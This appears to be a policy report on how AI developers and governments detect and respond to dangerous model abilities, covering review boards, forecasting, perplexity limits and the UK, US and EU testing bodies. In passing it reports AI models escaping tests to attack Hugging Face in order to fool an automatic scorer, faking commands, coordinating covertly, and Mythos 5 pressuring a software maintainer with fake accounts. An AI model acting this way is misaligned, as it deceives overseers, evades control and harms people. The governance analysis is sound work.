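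Some users may have discovered the Bing chatbot's bad behavior earlier. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes evidence, pointed out by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, that Microsoft had tried the chatbot in India in late 2022 and that it had behaved badly there too. If so, ordinary users warned Microsoft about ten weeks before the wider launch. It is not known whether anyone passed their complaints to the people who approved the launch or to the board.

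The board would have been a suitable place to send them. Microsoft described its review as focused on safety and alignment, so a chatbot that threatened people fell within its scope even if the model had no dangerous skill. The companies had also set up the board a year before the test. But the board evidently had no way to keep Microsoft from switching the model on. An engineer at Bing with access to GPT-4 could start a small test whether or not the board had met, and it is easy not to think of a small test in one country as a release.

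Microsoft now has its own Frontier Governance Framework, one of twelve published safety policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares. These policies commonly include capability thresholds, as the joint board's procedures did. Microsoft does not appear to have announced what became of the joint board.

### What a council can catch

Like a single central team, a council can notice dangerous combinations of abilities, because it brings together people who would otherwise each see only part of a problem. Its senior members can also commit money and staff immediately. Google's preparations for a critical level may involve background checks, stronger protection of its models and round-the-clock security staff, which a team of testers could not order by itself.

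These strengths matter most for dangers that somebody has already identified. A council's members have other jobs and little time to look for new dangers. If a council meets for two hours to consider ten models and products, each gets 12 minutes, and the members must rely on a summary that someone else wrote. They can question a number in the summary, but they are unlikely to ask about a strange result that was left out.

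If a council meets monthly, it will also take about two weeks, on average, to discuss a new warning. OpenAI had that long between its June alert and the Hugging Face break-in. Google has escalation procedures that might be faster, but it has not published how they work or how often its councils meet.

Senior reviewers can have a reason to discount a warning, because the people with enough authority to delay a model are often the ones who promised it to customers or investors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar problem, since the leadership it advises appoints its members. A council also spreads responsibility among its members, so if a release goes badly, each can point out that the others approved it too.

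Two changes would help with most of these problems. Testers could have the right to put an item on a council's agenda without a manager's consent, so that senior people see results nobody asked for. This would have given complaints from India a route to the Deployment Safety Board. Engineers could also build the approval into the release system, so that no model reaches users, even a few thousand in one country, until the council has recorded its decision. Microsoft would then have had to ask the board before there were any complaints.

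## Forecasting teams and how far their predictions were used

A review council can discuss only the dangers that somebody brings to it, and forecasters are supposed to raise them before the model is built. Developers have long been able to predict a future model's loss, or average prediction error, very accurately, but they have been much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do. Outsiders can link few of the developers' forecasts to a decision.

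### Predicting the average

Developers forecast the loss with a scaling law:

loss = a × compute^(−b) + c

Compute is the amount of calculation used in training. The constant c is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant a sets how far above c a small model's error starts, and b sets how quickly the error falls toward c as compute increases.

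Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with 100 times the compute of the one before, and measures losses of 1.600, 1.231 and 0.998. The first step reduced the loss by 0.369 and the second by 0.233, which is 63 per cent as much. If the law holds, the developer can predict before training a fourth model that the next hundredfold increase will reduce the loss by 63 per cent of 0.233, or 0.147, to 0.851. (Counting the smallest run as one unit of compute, these figures fit a = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 0.6.)

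The fourth model might learn to write working attacks on web browsers, a skill that affects, say, one token in 100,000. Even if the loss on those tokens dropped from 3 to 0.5, the average loss would fall by only 0.000025. A forecaster could predict 0.851 correctly to three decimal places without anticipating the skill. Two models with equal losses can also have different skills, since one may have improved at chemistry and the other at tax law.

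Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this contrast in a 2022 paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, with three-digit addition as one example. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with up to 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 per cent. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected the largest to do badly too. Part of the jump may come from scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers, though such answers are no use to someone who needs the right sum.

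OpenAI tried to predict both GPT-4's loss and one of its skills. According to its technical report of March 2023, staff predicted the final loss very closely shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, they also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems. They left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On a different test, which asked whether a past bet had been sensible given the odds, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

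The programming forecast worked because somebody had chosen the test in advance and small models could already solve some of the problems.

### Who has held the job

OpenAI had a Foresight team by 2020, which measured and forecast AI progress. Team member Danny Hernandez co-wrote an analysis that year that found the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months. Little else about the team is public. It is unclear whom the team reported to, and no known safety decision depended on its work.

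Forecasting probably influenced OpenAI's spending. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models, which gave the company good reason to expect that a much larger model would be worth the money. GPT-3 followed within months. A research chief who has to justify a training budget will want that kind of forecast. No one in particular has a similar need for a warning about a dangerous ability, so it is more likely to go unread unless the rules specify who must respond to it.

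The Preparedness team's rules did specify this. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, issued before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, still described the team as "identifying, forecasting and quantifying frontier capabilities". OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of the team's dated forecasts, so outsiders cannot score them. At least two sets of preparations in 2025, for biology and cybersecurity, depended on forecasts that models were approaching a threshold. OpenAI has not said which staff made those forecasts.

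In February 2026 OpenAI created the post of chief futurist for Joshua Achiam. He had led its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* quotes Achiam as writing that he would support the company's mission "by studying how the world will change". Such study is closer to horizon scanning than to predicting what the next model will be able to do.

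OpenAI did not say who Achiam would report to, and it was unclear whether he would have a team, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*. He planned to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at the company. In July he announced that he was leaving. OpenAI did not say whether it would replace him or keep the post, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). No public evidence connects his work in those five months to a decision about a model. A futurist without a known manager or a right to be heard at launch meetings would have had to rely on colleagues' goodwill, which Achiam may well have had after nearly nine years at the company.

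Anthropic planned a forecasting programme when it launched its Institute in March 2026. *Anthropic Launches The Anthropic Institute* (Shapiro, 2026) names the people who would lead the Institute's work on the rule of law and on the economics of transformative AI, but nobody to lead forecasting. The Institute was also hiring a small analytical staff to combine research from its teams. The Institute is closer to Anthropic's models than any outside forecaster could be.

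No public evidence yet shows that a decision depended on the programme. The best candidate is Anthropic's statement to investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, which it based partly on what it expected from future models. That expectation could have come from the Institute, but it seems at least as likely to have come from the training staff who make scaling forecasts for their own purposes.

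### A forecast that OpenAI acted on

The clearest case of a forecast changing a developer's plans is OpenAI's forecast of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI tests its models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant proves that it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 solved 27 per cent of these challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76 per cent in November. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, OpenAI wrote that it expected the trend to continue and was now "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" under its Preparedness Framework.

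A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using flaws unknown to the defenders, or if it can significantly help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. A score of 76 per cent on puzzles does not establish either ability, so the announcement rested on a prediction about later models.

A forecaster would do better to extrapolate the odds of solving a challenge than the scores themselves, because a straight line through the two scores would pass 100 per cent, which is impossible, within seven weeks. The odds rose from 27:73 to 76:24, or by a factor of about 8.6. Another increase of the same size would bring the score to 96 per cent by February 2026. The contest would then be nearly useless as a measure, and testers would need something harder.

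Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, especially when one came from a general model, GPT-5, and the other from a model built for long programming tasks, Codex-Max. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI attributed much of the recent improvement to models working longer without human help, which lets them try many attacks by brute force. Part of the increase could therefore have been a one-time gain.

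However, a forecast can justify OpenAI's preparations even if it is more likely than not to be wrong about the next model. Suppose safeguards take four months to build and a new model is ready every two months. A company that starts building them only after a test finds a dangerous ability will have to hold back that model and the next one, or release them without adequate protection. If it starts early and the ability appears later than forecast, it has spent some money too soon.

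This forecast proved right about two months after the announcement, in February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity. By then OpenAI had said it was training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its products for attacks and paying outside experts to try to defeat its defences. It had also promised special access for people who defend computer systems, and a Frontier Risk Council of security practitioners to advise on where useful abilities became dangerous. The announcement does not identify the forecaster or the executive who adopted the planning assumption.

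OpenAI's staff had predicted the skill correctly, but most of these measures were meant to stop customers from misusing a model. The company's list also included egress controls, which restrict what can leave a network. Seven months later, its own models still got out during tests and attacked Hugging Face.

### Forecasts that missed

Outside experts have made forecasts that are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory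 experiments.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A health ministry that trusted the forecast might have scheduled its preparations for the end of the decade. The experts also considered a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They expected safeguards on the models and compulsory checks by DNA suppliers to cut the annual risk in that scenario from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent.

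Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about how much such knowledge helps in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from summer 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people beforehand how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

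| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit from AI. But if the median forecast had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they underestimated how hard their routine work is for a beginner, though a sample of 17 is too small to establish that.

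These errors concern two different things, test scores and practical results, so a developer can't correct both by making every forecast more alarming. It needs to forecast separately when a model will answer expert questions and when a novice will be able to use the answers. The trial used models that are now well over a year old, so its results are weak evidence of what novices could do with those of late 2026.

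Trends can also change pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its general capability index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted only a little over half of the improvement that followed.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting for years, helped investigate the Hugging Face incident for METR and afterwards listed five things she had been very wrong about. The models' behaviour surprised her more than their skill. She had assumed that a few models had broken out separately, and had thought reports of them leaving notes for one another might be a misunderstanding. The investigators found more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week on one board.

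She had also expected the models to be stealing answers, but they had already found a way to work them out and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked commands, in which a model appeared to run one command while running another.

Cotra was guessing from incomplete reports about an event that had already happened, so this was not a failed prediction in the usual sense. But it does reveal a gap in what forecasters look at, since a chart of hacking scores would not have helped anyone expect cooperation, sacrifice or forged records. At the end of August, Cotra made a new forecast that others can check. She thought that within six months frontier models would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running covertly inside an AI company.

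### Betting inside companies

If information about an ability is scattered among employees, a company can try to collect it by letting them bet. In a simple prediction market, a share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30 per cent chance. An engineer who knows that a project is in trouble can profit by betting against it, without confronting her manager.

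Corporate prediction markets have been fairly accurate. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied those at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. The Ford market's forecasts of weekly car sales had a mean squared error 25 per cent lower than those of the company's expert, which means a typical error about 13 per cent smaller. The evidence for this improvement was not strong (p = 0.104).

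Prices in Google's internal prediction market closely matched how often the predicted outcomes occurred, but they were too optimistic about the company's success. Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10 per cent of the trades and were more likely to bet on success. Experienced traders bet against such errors, and the bias faded over time. The market covered more than 60 per cent of the company's quarterly goals. It left out some projects that were too secret for a market open to all employees, as many unreleased AI models would be today.

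At least one decision followed from the bets. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for an important project, and employees were betting heavily that it would fail again. An executive joked to the whole company about the "lack of brown-nosing", then explained that management had looked into the problem and changed its plans. Google made the hire that quarter. The bets were useful because a senior person read them, took an embarrassing forecast seriously, and could change the plan.

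The companies nevertheless stopped running the prediction markets that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied, as the economist Robin Hanson noted in a comment described in Information Transfer Economics (2015). Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* reports that trials at Microsoft, the CIA and elsewhere were all small and had mixed success.

Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* gives an insider's account of the company's markets. The first, Prophit, opened in 2005, and about a fifth of employees eventually placed bets. The team saw it mainly as a trial for a public product, but American gambling law was an obstacle, and after the financial crisis regulators were reluctant to allow new kinds of market. The engineers moved on, and Prophit closed in 2011.

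Dan Schwarz started a second market, Gleangen, in 2020 and intended it to influence decisions. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees had used it, but he struggled to persuade managers to give it resources. At the self-driving car company Waymo, where he had built an earlier prototype, a vice-president told him that the forecasts would help communicate safety measurements across the company, but then objected that his division wanted to restrict that information.

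Google's supply chain managers mostly accepted that a prediction market would improve their forecasts of how much computing equipment to buy, but they had little reason to adopt one. Their superiors judged them on whether other teams could understand, adjust and use the forecasts, so greater accuracy would have brought them little credit. A new process might also have upset delicate agreements about who got scarce equipment. Schwarz blames himself for not learning early enough what the managers needed.

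In 2022 Schwarz and the leaders of Google's language-model teams launched a forecasting contest about language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later. Google's top executives scrambled to respond, but most employees who worked closely with LaMDA, the company's own model, were much less surprised. The contest had not closed that gap because its questions were about Google rather than its competitors. Employees had bet on the size of the next LaMDA and on whether Google would put a language model into Gmail. Schwarz later concluded that executives would have wanted to know the size of the next GPT model and whether Microsoft would put one into Outlook. He also thinks managers find forecasts about competitors much easier to accept, because they don't make anyone's project at the company look bad.

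Better forecasting questions would have helped Google anticipate ChatGPT, but they would help less with an ability nobody has imagined, because someone has to describe an event before anyone can bet on it.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using the smoothest forecast in the field, that of perplexity, to decide when developers should stop. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 0.99 it is about 2.7, which means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.76 it is about 2.1.

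OpenAI published its own models' loss on its private test of unreleased code for the first time. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since gone below 0.8 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

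The proposal has an advantage over a limit on compute because developers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same compute, and the loss reflects those improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who made this argument in a personal comment.

But Mowshowitz notes that the published loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems and work for hours on their own. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have thought the models weren't improving, because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning and other work after the first stage of training.

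Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage. As the basis for a limit, he thought it had three drawbacks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, explains that the first is its blindness to reinforcement learning, and lists losses for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's general capability index:

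| Model | Loss after the first stage of training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A model's loss does not determine its ability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

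Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could change a model's loss by adjusting how it trains or tests the model. His third was that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He proposed combining several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

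Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress might continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as the capability of the best such models overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a cap gave developers a reason to put all their effort into the later stages.

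Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two curves fall but not their levels. The researchers trying to lower the loss would be the first, and perhaps the only ones, to know that their company was approaching a limit. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on ways to check one another's safety claims. Kaplan also raised the possibility of independent testers and evaluators based inside the companies, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

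Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks a new wave of advances in the first stage of training could come as soon as 2027. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said in response to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point. A head of research could use Pachocki's range to plan when to have stronger monitoring ready, but an evaluation team would still need somebody to name the abilities and write tests for them.

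## Government AI institutes in Britain, the United States and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European Union's AI Office also employ people to test models for dangerous abilities. Only the EU office has legal powers over developers, but it has no routine access to models before release. In 2026, researchers testing unreleased models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. American security agencies issued the warning, and none of the three AI bodies was visibly involved.

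| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the body sits | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | European Commission, in its directorate-general for digital policy (DG CONNECT) |
| Whom its head answers to | Ultimately the science secretary | The Commerce Department and, informally, a White House office | The leadership of DG CONNECT and, above it, the commissioners |
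| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, developer by developer | Voluntary agreements with five developers | No routine access |
| What it can do with an alarming result | Tell the developer and ministers, and publish | Tell the developer and other agencies | Demand documents, test the model, and seek changes or a withdrawal, backed by fines |

### Britain's testers

AISI publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report, which tracks how models' abilities change over time. This requires comparable tests of successive models from several companies. AISI's record of hacking tests helped to compare Claude Mythos Preview with earlier models, but such records are less useful for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

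Anthropic's Mythos 5 surprised the institute itself in July 2026. During a hacking test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. AISI (2026) reports that the institute has since worked extensively on the security of its evaluations, the isolation of its test environments and its monitoring.

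Its staff also replayed the test in simulation to investigate why the model had done this (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid arguments for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic could not easily have established this itself, because it has no special access to its rivals' systems. The researchers advise other testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing around it is real.

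Anthropic responded to the incident with its own analysis of the model's behaviour. The most recent link between British testing and a release decision dates from early 2025, when Anthropic drew on British and American government results in choosing the safety level for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The influence of those results is hard to measure because Anthropic's own tests pointed to the same level. The government results may have made the company more confident without changing its choice.

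AISI sees unreleased models only because developers agree to show them. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. This dependence could tempt testers to soften their criticism, because a company that dislikes one report may be slower to share its next model. There is some evidence that AISI did not do so, since it published its unflattering study of Mythos 5 in October, about six weeks after Jones's article.

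Because the institute is part of a ministry, its testers can also take alarming findings to the science secretary without the developer's permission. The science secretary can then telephone the company's chief executive, alert the security services or propose a law. A minister who hopes to attract AI companies to Britain may be reluctant to do any of these, but does not have a launch date to meet.

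### An American centre without a permanent head

The US centre has had a much less stable year. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* names Chris Fall as the new director in May, but he resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with President Trump's preferred term for AI.

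The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why the centre's reports on the safety of particular AI systems were no longer public. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had by then urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is a little surprising, though a developer may prefer one competent federal tester to several agencies with different demands.

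On paper, the centre's access to models improved during the same period. The government's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

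Developers may give the centre versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can learn more from these versions about what a model can do. The version customers use may refuse 99 out of 100 requests for help with a dangerous virus. Testing only that version measures how well the refusals work, but shows little about how much the model would help someone who got round them or stole the model.

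Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both effects are possible, but the arrangement looks risky for the centre in its current condition. A permanent director with a reputation to protect might use a White House connection to get a warning heard quickly. An acting director who also has to run NIST has less time to defend an unwelcome result. Because the centre no longer publishes, few outsiders would notice if the official who received a finding did not pass it on.

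### The National Security Agency as judge

Four weeks after the centre announced its new agreements, Trump gave other agencies the leading role in a new review of unreleased models. His executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of designing the review. The NSA collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and CISA helps defend civilian ones. The three must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among others.

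Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies assess the model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the NSA's director decides whether the model is covered after consulting CISA's director, two White House officials and others. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

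This timing improves on a check just before public release. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies in April, those companies were the first outsiders who could have misused it or lost control of it. Under the new process, government testers could see a similar model before such companies do.

But every step is voluntary. The order cannot be used to require a licence or permission for new models. A developer may release a model even if the NSA's director has just declared it dangerously good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the review could miss a risk: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short.

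The definition covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at designing pathogens would not qualify. The review also depends on the developer submitting the model, which it is most likely to do when it already suspects a problem and is planning a release. A prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face might never be reviewed.

The NSA leads the work on the threshold and then decides which models have reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests independently. These centres already have secure premises and do not depend on developers for funding. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision.

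An assessor with a security clearance could check the tests without making them public. This would take time and money, but a second opinion seems well worth it when the public will never see the threshold.

The administration has also been secretive about the procedure. It finalised the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measurements or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It had still not published the document on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Officials had just briefed selected companies on the framework when OpenAI told the administration about Astra that August. According to Axios, the companies still had questions about how to approach the government, how long a review would take and who would carry it out.

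The US government can also stop a model by other means, such as the export control directive that suspended access to two of Anthropic's models, so an alarming test result could have serious consequences for a developer. However, the June order does not specify how a result could lead to a suspension, so neither testers nor the developers who volunteer models can know what consequences a result might have.

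In the autumn the White House added two more arrangements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. Then, on 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, but nobody from the AI centre.

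An American developer with a worrying result now has at least four plausible federal contacts: the AI centre, the NSA, the White House cyber office and Clayton's task force. A large company with a Washington office can call all four, but it is less clear which of them has to act, and each could reasonably assume that another is doing so.

### How Europe's qualified alert works

The EU's AI Office has much stronger formal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can use the Office to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine developers that do not comply. These powers became fully available in August 2026. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, so the Office does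 not routinely see models before release, whereas British and American testers often do.

The Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to catch what the Office might miss. The panel can send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for posing systemic risk. Meeting those conditions brings stricter duties for the developer. Article 90, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the panel to set out the facts and its reasons and to name a contact at the company.

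*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members can start preparing an alert without waiting for the Commission to ask. A simple majority of the whole panel, currently at least 31 of 60 members, must then approve it. The panel sends the alert through a secure system, and the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or seek changes. If it decides to act, it must first inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Otherwise it closes the alert.

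The Office therefore has to respond to an alert but does not have to act on it, and the regulation does not explicitly require it to explain a decision to close one. This omission looks odd because the same regulation does require the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company documents. If the Office closed an alert without explanation, the panel might not know whether the Office had found an error in the warning, thought the risk too small or wanted to avoid a dispute with an American company.

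Two weeks is fast for a public authority, but the wait can be longer because the period begins only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first. Gathering the evidence could take longer still. If panel members want confidential documents from a developer, a third of the panel, or 20 people, must authorise a request. The Office then has another two weeks to decide on the request, and the developer needs time to reply.

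The confidentiality rules also create a difficulty, because only the member leading the task and two contributors may see the documents. If these documents were the main evidence for an alert, at least 28 of the 31 votes would have to come from experts who had not read them. The three could presumably describe their conclusions in general terms, but their colleagues would be right to hesitate before accusing a company on that basis. The procedure works better for dangers visible in public research, or in a model anyone can test, than for those hidden inside a developer.

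The members are well qualified to recognise such dangers. They include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. They are not allowed to work for a developer or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence. This protects them from commercial pressure, but it also means they miss the informal conversations in which an engineer might mention that a model has done something strange.

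In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the alert during the year before the Commission's full powers began, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it announced the panel's appointment only on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, so for about ten of those twelve months there was nobody to issue an alert.

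The panel does not appear to have issued an alert since. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, a page last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. The meeting took place eleven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The experts may have given useful advice informally, and they could conceivably have issued a confidential alert. But no public alert followed several well-publicised incidents in the summer of 2026 that might have warranted one.

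### Who received the cryptography warning

When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, they had to decide whom to tell. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update cannot repair them. Users have to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of NIST standards that uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Most organisations will have to replace parts of many systems to do this, and they will not start until a source they trust warns them publicly.

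Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reconstruct the week in which that warning came out.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | The two companies separately find the weaknesses and report them to the US government |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that unreleased models have found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers consider impractical |
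| 2 December | The NSA calls for an immediate speed-up of the move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures from AI companies; eight technology companies support it |
| 2 December | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office state that there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 5 December | The companies confirm their discoveries, and Clayton and the White House issue supporting messages |

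Neither the companies nor the government has said which agency heard first. The NSA evidently had the information by 2 December and was probably an early contact, because it judges AI hacking ability for the government. The published statements do not mention the American AI centre, AISI or the EU AI Office, though any of them may have been briefed privately. On the public evidence, the security agencies were in practice the receivers of the information, because they decided how serious the problem was and told others what to do.

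They were also the sensible choices. The NSA employs many cryptographers who can check whether an attack works, and network operators are used to following its advice. The AI centre could have confirmed that a model could find the flaws, but it has no comparable standing to tell banks and ministries to replace their encryption. Its parent, NIST, would still have been an obvious body to consult about the new standards.

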